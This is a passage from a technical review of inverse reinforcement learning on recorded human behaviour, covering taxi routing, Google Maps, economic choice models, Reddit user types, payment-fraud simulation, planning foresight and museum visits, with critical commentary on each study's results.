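The trees also became harder to read as the tasks became more complex. The tree for recognising handwritten digits from 0 to 9 had 15 questions, and Kalra and Brown found it difficult to tell exactly how it worked. On two Atari games, the best results came from averaging over the leaves, which makes the reward less readable, and typical scores were still lower than with a neural-network reward.

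*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested decision trees on people as explanations of an AI agent's decisions, not as rewards. It found that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, were more beneficial. An example for the driver is "Route A would be better if it had two turns instead of four". Such statements are easy to calculate from a short reward, so people may benefit from the reward without reading its weights.

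### Correcting a model of oneself

None of these experiments asked people to read a reward inferred from their own behaviour and correct it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* comes closest. Its participants responded to an explanation of what a robot had got wrong, but they corrected the robot through demonstrations instead of editing its reward.

Sanneman and Shah describe a 2019 method by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes that builds a model of the user. The robot infers from a person's actions which reward they seem to be following, then explains what they appear to have missed. The person does not correct the robot's model of them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' study of personalised language models, volunteers judged the answers produced with the weights inferred for them, but not the weights themselves.

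The evidence that people can read *GRACE*'s programs, the HalfCheetah formula and PARED's 44 coefficients also comes from the researchers who built them. The experiments did not test whether an ordinary user could trace a score to its parts or would notice a mistake.

People can sometimes check a reward without reading it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) focuses on whether a reward accurately captures a particular person's preferences. A driver could test this by ranking a few trips and checking whether the reward ranks them in the same order. If the rankings differ, the driver knows that something is wrong, but still needs readable weights to find out what.

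To test self-correction directly, researchers would show drivers two sets of penalties, their own and another driver's, and ask which is theirs. The second set is necessary because many of Ryan and colleagues' personas also matched other users. The drivers would then edit their own penalties, and researchers would check whether the edited reward predicted the next month's trips better than the original. If it did not, the drivers might have described how they would like to drive instead of how they do.

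## Models of recorded human behaviour

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, unlike in simulation. Researchers therefore have to judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour they didn't use to fit it, and by whether its weights make sense to someone who knows the activity.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded the GPS positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these because they were very short, went in circles or were too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, to fit one reward function for all the drivers, and tested it on the other 7,403.

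The reward describes a route by 22 totals. Seventeen are the miles driven on roads of a given type, speed or number of lanes. The other five count how often the driver went straight, turned left or right, or made a hard left or hard right. Each model in the table was given the start and destination of a trip and predicted a single route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
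|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The fastest-route model uses only road speeds and no data from the drivers. Most of the best model's accuracy therefore comes from assuming that drivers save time, and their learned preferences add about 6 percentage points. The maximum-entropy model also gave the recorded routes about 2.9 times the probability that the action-by-action model did, averaged on a log scale.

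To make the weights readable, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that cars drive at 65 miles per hour on an interstate, so that a mile takes 55 seconds, and converted the other weights to seconds. For example, if a mile of interstate lowered the reward by 0.5 and a left turn by 0.1, the turn would count as 11 seconds. The learned model also adds a fixed 1.4 seconds for every stretch of road, so a route of 60 stretches counts as 42 seconds longer than an otherwise identical route of 30.

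The seconds assigned to a turn include both the time a driver loses at the junction and anything else the driver dislikes about turning, and the record does not separate the two. Every mile counts towards one road type, one speed class and one lane class, so adding the same amount to all the road-type weights and subtracting it from all the speed weights leaves the reward of every route unchanged. The differences between road types stay the same, but the weight on an interstate mile changes. If the conversion to seconds relies on that weight alone, the figures for turns change too.

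The same model can also predict a driver's destination. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each destination by a ratio. The numerator is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes to that destination from the car's present position, and the denominator is the same sum for all routes from the start of the trip. If a car has driven west, the ratio is tiny for destinations in the east, because driving west was a poor way to reach them. Ziebart and colleagues suggest using these predictions to warn drivers of traffic ahead without asking where they are going. They also expected that passively observing a single user would be enough to personalise route recommendations, but they tested only the reward shared by all 25 drivers.

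### Google Maps and the case for scale

The taxi model has 22 weights, so it does not distinguish between local roads with the same speed and number of lanes. Ziebart and colleagues planned to add features for particular roads, which could explain why drivers avoid a steep street in winter or avoid another road only during rush hour.

Google has since applied IRL on a far larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL. These percentages can't be compared with those of the taxi study, which measured something else against a different baseline.

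Extra parameters let a model learn local facts that nobody would think to list as features, such as a gate that is marked closed on the map but usually stands open. If enough drivers go through it, a model with a separate weight for that road can learn to recommend it. This requires a huge number of recorded trips. Even with 110 million, there is less than one trip for every three parameters, so each trip has to inform many parameters at once.

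A single road's weight in such a model can show that drivers like the road more than its length and speed suggest, but not why, and nobody could read through millions of weights. Unlike a penalty per left turn, a road's weight is also useless in another city. The main drawback for modelling one user is that each person drives on only a tiny fraction of the roads, so a personal reward still needs a short list of features.

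### Predicting what people do after a change

Economists use dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart of IRL, mostly to predict what people would do under conditions that do not exist yet, such as untried tax rates. Rawat and Rust call models that infer preferences for this purpose structural. They contrast these with reduced-form models, which only summarise behaviour, much as behaviour cloning does.

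A structural model can also estimate whether a change would make people better off. In the Danish study of car taxes, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would together benefit most citizens, raise more revenue from cars and reduce CO₂ emissions. A clone of Danish car buyers could not show that most citizens would benefit, because it contains no preferences. The study also allowed the car market to reach a new equilibrium, whereas the two-route driver's model ignores how other people's choices change the outcome. If the city opened a new 11-minute route and thousands of drivers moved to it, the route would soon take longer than 11 minutes.

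IRL researchers often treat the driver's occasional trips on route A as imperfect decisions. Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models instead assume that the driver always picks the best option but knows things the analyst does not, such as a parcel to collect on route A today. Under the standard assumption about how such hidden reasons vary, both explanations give the same choice probabilities.

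The two accounts can still differ on whether a change is good for the driver. Suppose the city opens route C, which takes 11 minutes and has 2 turns. With penalties of 0.43 per minute and 0.75 per turn, both accounts predict that the driver will take B on about half of all trips, C on 37% and A on 13%.

If the hidden reasons are real, the value of having a set of routes is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated rewards. Opening route C raises this value by 0.46, equivalent to saving about 64 seconds per trip. If the variation is only carelessness, the value is the average reward of the routes the driver takes. Opening route C lowers this average by the equivalent of 2 seconds per trip, because it draws more trips away from the better route B than from the worse route A. A planner deciding whether to build route C would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same weights, depending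 on which explanation is right, and recording more trips would not show which one is.

The 64-second estimate is also valid only if the hidden reasons for taking route C are unrelated to those for taking route B. If the two routes share most of their roads, C adds less real choice, and the estimate is too high.

### Habits on Reddit

Online platforms record far more decisions per person than a taxi company does. In *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025) studied 662 Reddit users with 5.9 million interactions over six years, or about 8,900 each. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to associate with one another. The study examined whether users who discuss the same topics also behave alike.

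A separate model was fitted to each user. At every step the user is in one of 12 states, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and takes one of 6 actions, such as starting a thread, posting an agreeing reply or waiting for an answer. A language model trained on labelled debates classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

The reward is a neural network, but with 12 states it comes down to 12 numbers per user, which would fit in a short table. Yuan and colleagues based their analysis on the policies that follow from these rewards instead. Each policy is a table of 12 × 6 action probabilities, and grouping similar ones produced five types of user:

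| Type | Users | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Root favoured | 263 | Mostly comments directly on posts, with some replies to others |
| Balanced | 136 | Mixes both, with slightly more replies |
| Disagreers | 124 | Often posts disagreeing replies, especially after disagreement |
| Root only | 114 | Comments on posts and rarely replies to anyone |
| Thread creators | 25 | Starts threads and rarely joins other discussions |

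Users with similar interests mostly behaved alike, but there were exceptions. Fans of football and of the video game League of Legends discussed almost entirely different topics, yet the users most absorbed in the game's topics behaved most like the football fans.

Yuan and colleagues write that the disagreers' purpose seems to be to disagree with others. A policy can't show this, because someone who replies only to correct mistakes could have the same table of probabilities as someone who enjoys quarrelling. The labels can also mislead. Only 5 of the 45 users from The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that Reddit later banned, were disagreers. When the researchers read 100 comments from the forum, they found much abuse, but the users mostly agreed with one another about its targets.

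It is also unclear how much IRL contributed. With thousands of interactions per user and only 72 entries in the table, counting how often each user took each action in each state might give much the same result. A reward would become useful for predicting how users would respond to a change in the platform, such as Reddit hiding disagreeing replies, but Yuan and colleagues did not test such a change. They caution that IRL needs a lot of data to avoid biased estimates and may not give meaningful results on platforms with sparse data.

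### Payment fraud

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of the same form as the driver's. Its fixed features describe a payment's amount, timing and method, and the outcomes of earlier payments. Some features are products of an earlier outcome and the next action. Like "turn in heavy traffic", they allow the same action to score differently after a failed payment than after a successful one.

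The data came from the payment company Ant International and contained 3.46 million labelled payment sequences from about 1.29 million users. The demonstrations were the training sequences that ended in fraud. The method alternates between updating the weights, as in the two-route example, and retraining a policy. A simulation of the company's risk-control system determines the outcome of each generated payment.

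The company uses the finished policy to generate artificial fraud sequences, which it adds to the training data of its fraud detectors. It does not use the reward to block payments. The table shows, in percentage points, how much adding these sequences changed the share of all fraud that each detector placed among the riskiest 2% of payments.

| Sequences added to the training data | Company's own detector | TabFormer | GraphSAGE | XGBoost |
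|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated with the learned reward | +1.6 | −1.6 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Generated without the outcome–action products in the reward | +0.7 | −1.9 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| Generated by behaviour cloning | −0.4 | −3.0 | +3.4 | −1.3 |
| Copies of real fraud | +1.1 | −1.7 | +1.1 | +0.3 |

The reward produced more useful sequences than cloning for all four detectors. The comparison is fairer than most because the clone had the same policy network and chose from candidate payments constructed the same way. The products were also worth including. But two of the four detectors gained nothing from the generated sequences, and for the company's own detector, copying real fraud achieved two thirds of the improvement without any learning.

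He and colleagues also tried the method on a public dataset with only 109 fraudulent sequences and no record of payment outcomes. With the generated sequences, all four detectors caught a smaller share of the fraud, by 0.1 to 1.3 points, although two became better at ranking payments overall. The small number of demonstrations may not be the only cause of the drop in fraud caught, since the payment outcomes were also missing.

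The company then ran a 30-day test on part of its real traffic. With the generated sequences, the share of fraud among the riskiest 2% of payments rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and identified 250 more users involved in fraud. This prevented losses of $9,738, or about $25 for each additional payment caught.

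Analysts use the reward more directly. For each payment in a suspicious history, the system subtracts the average reward of the candidate payments from the reward of the actual payment. A run of positive differences marks a part of the history that resembles the demonstrations, and the analyst can see which features contributed most. In one case, He and colleagues turned such a run into a simple rule, which matched 35 of 885 fraudulent histories (4.0%) and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones (0.2%). The pattern is real but covers a small part of all fraud. The online test measured the detectors, so it does not show whether analysts work faster or better with the scores.

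Readable weights may not describe what someone values. A person who commits fraud presumably wants money, and the weights describe the payment habits they use to get it. If the company changed its defences, those habits could become useless, and the weights could be wrong about the same people the following month even though their goal had not changed.

### How far ahead people look

Most IRL methods assume that people take all future rewards into account. In the Google Maps work, a model that planned only ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning distance change from moment to moment.

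Their method learns one reward per person with a version of AIRL and trains several policies on it. In a task where people cross a road, one policy adds up the rewards of the next 2 steps explicitly, and the others add up 3, 5 or 10. Each uses a learned estimate for everything further ahead. A small network called the router then decides how much each policy counts in a given state:

π(a|s) = Σₕ p(h|s) · πₕ(a|s)

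Here πₕ is the policy that looks h steps ahead, and p(h|s) is the router's weight for it in state s. The weights are meant to show how far ahead the person was looking.

The data came from two real-time computer tasks. In one, 52 people each made 85 to 146 attempts to cross a road with traffic. In the other, 47 people each made 44 to 168 attempts to overtake cars on a highway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's action in attempts not used for fitting. It also shows the difference between the person's success rate and the model's when the model acted on its own.

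| Method | Crossing, actions predicted | Crossing, gap in success | Highway, actions predicted | Highway, gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 19.0 points | 79.4% | 14.1 points |
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 28.0 points | 62.9% | 12.3 points |
| State-dependent foresight | 64.7% | 17.8 points | 71.8% | 11.9 points |

Variable foresight clearly improved on AIRL, but cloning still predicted individual actions best. On the highway, cloning was right 79.4% of the time, but people did nothing on 79.4% of the steps, so always predicting "do nothing" would have done as well as cloning and better than either reward. The probabilities that the models assigned to people's actions are more informative. For the new method, their geometric mean was 21% in the crossing task and 22% on the highway, barely more than the 20% from guessing at random among five actions. For cloning,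 it was 39% and 54%.

The rewards did contain information that a clone lacks. In the crossing task, Kim and colleagues divided the situations into ten kinds by position and distance to the nearest car. The reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, although people waited more often in six of them. A sensible interpretation is that people want to cross and wait because a car is coming, whereas a clone would show only that they wait. However, the reward is a small neural network, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that it is the person's true reward.

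They also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. People whose planning distance varied less from state to state reported more anxiety, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer significant after adjusting for task performance. A simulation showed that this correlation could also arise if people differed only in their usual planning distance. On the highway, more impulsive people increased their planning distance more when a car was just ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment). This is the strongest result, but the underlying measure agreed poorly when the model was retrained on the same data (correlations of 0.17 to 0.28 between trainings).

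Kim and colleagues discuss the risks of inferring mental traits from the way someone plays a game. They warn against using these estimates for diagnosis or screening without independent replication, and add that the model does not account for demographic differences in how people plan. Participants in the crossing task gave written consent and were paid.

### Museum visitors

In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) had far fewer demonstrations than the other studies, with 26 recorded visits to a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. They used 18 visits to fit the reward, 4 to make choices about the model and 4 to test it. The features φ are a visitor's distances from the 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates in the room.

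The reward has one parameter per feature, as in the driver's model, but the parameters θ mark a preferred point instead of acting as weights. The reward falls with the squared distance d from that point:

R = −½d²

With ordinary distance, each feature contributes separately. Suppose there are two features and the preferred value of both is 0. Being 1 unit away on one feature lowers the reward by 0.5, and being 1 unit away on both lowers it by 1. Rusu and colleagues measure distance in hyperbolic space instead, which is curved so that it has far more room away from the centre than flat space does. In the simplest version, the distance is

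d = arcosh(√(1 + |φ|²) · √(1 + |θ|²) − φ·θ)

where |φ| and |θ| are the lengths of the two lists and arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. Being 1 unit away on one feature now lowers the reward by 0.39, and being 1 unit away on both lowers it by 0.66, which is less than twice 0.39. How much a visitor's distance from one exhibit matters therefore depends on the distance from the others. The driver's model would need extra product features to express this, but here it requires no additional parameters.

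On the four test visits, the hyperbolic reward with the best curvature predicted visitors' paths and final positions more accurately than a weighted sum or a neural network. It had 15 parameters, while the network had 1,601. This fits the expectation that rewards with few parameters do well with little data, although four visits are too few to establish a ranking.

To check whether the combinations were real, Rusu and colleagues computed how strongly each pair of exhibits interacted in the reward. They compared this with how often visitors who came close to one exhibit in the pair also came close to the other. Across the 78 pairs, the correlation was 0.52, and it stayed about the same after they accounted for the distance between the exhibits. For the neural network, the correlation was 0.21 and not significant. The result is encouraging, but the visits came from the same small group of people,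 so it mainly shows that the reward captured a pattern in these data.

The way they calculated the interactions is also questionable. They varied the distances from two exhibits while holding the other 13 features, including the visitor's position, at their median values. Nobody can move closer to two exhibits without changing position, so the interactions partly describe places where no visitor could stand. The hyperbolic reward's parameters are also harder to read one at a time than the driver's costs, because the effect of each depends on all the others, although Rusu and colleagues present this reward as more interpretable.

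Ten unobtrusive cameras filmed visitors during opening hours over several months. Rusu and colleagues received only anonymous paths on a floor plan, not the video. An ethics board exempted the project from full review.

### Data from one person

IRL is attractive partly because it could let a machine adapt to a single user after observing them briefly. *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) applies this idea to self-driving cars. Passengers differ in what they find comfortable, and setting a car's acceleration and following distance by hand is tedious. Instead, the user drives the car manually, and IRL finds the feature weights that best fit their style. The car then uses those weights to plan its movements. Kuderer and colleagues showed that the method could reproduce different styles from real drivers' data.

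Driving style suits this approach because a driver continuously adjusts speed and distance, so even a short drive contains many informative decisions. A commute, however, involves few route choices, and they may be the same every day. How informative a set of demonstrations is therefore depends on the decisions in each one as well as the number of demonstrations.

| Record | Whose behaviour one reward describes | Demonstrations behind that reward |
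|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | 25 drivers together | About 1,850 trips |
| Google Maps | Users together | 110 million trips in all |
| Payment fraud, public data | All fraud in the data | 109 sequences |
| Museum visits | Visitors together | 18 visits |
| Reddit | One user | About 8,900 interactions |
| Road crossing | One participant | 85–146 attempts, including those kept for testing |
| Highway overtaking | One participant | 44–168 attempts, including those kept for testing |

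Rewards fitted to one person relied on long records of that person's behaviour. The highway attempts alone provided a median of 8,275 decisions per participant. The small sets of demonstrations came from several people, as did the data in the Singapore travel study, which covered a single day for each of its thousands of participants. A shared reward can predict the average driver or visitor well and still be wrong about a particular one.

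With little data from a person, a shared reward may still predict better than a personal one. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation with language models, a personal reward did better than one that ignored individual differences only after somewhere between five and ten comparisons. The corresponding number for drivers is unknown, although the Pittsburgh recordings could have provided an estimate. They contain about 370 usable trips per driver on average, enough to fit each driver's reward to 5, 20 or 100 trips and see when it begins to predict that driver's other trips better than the shared reward does.
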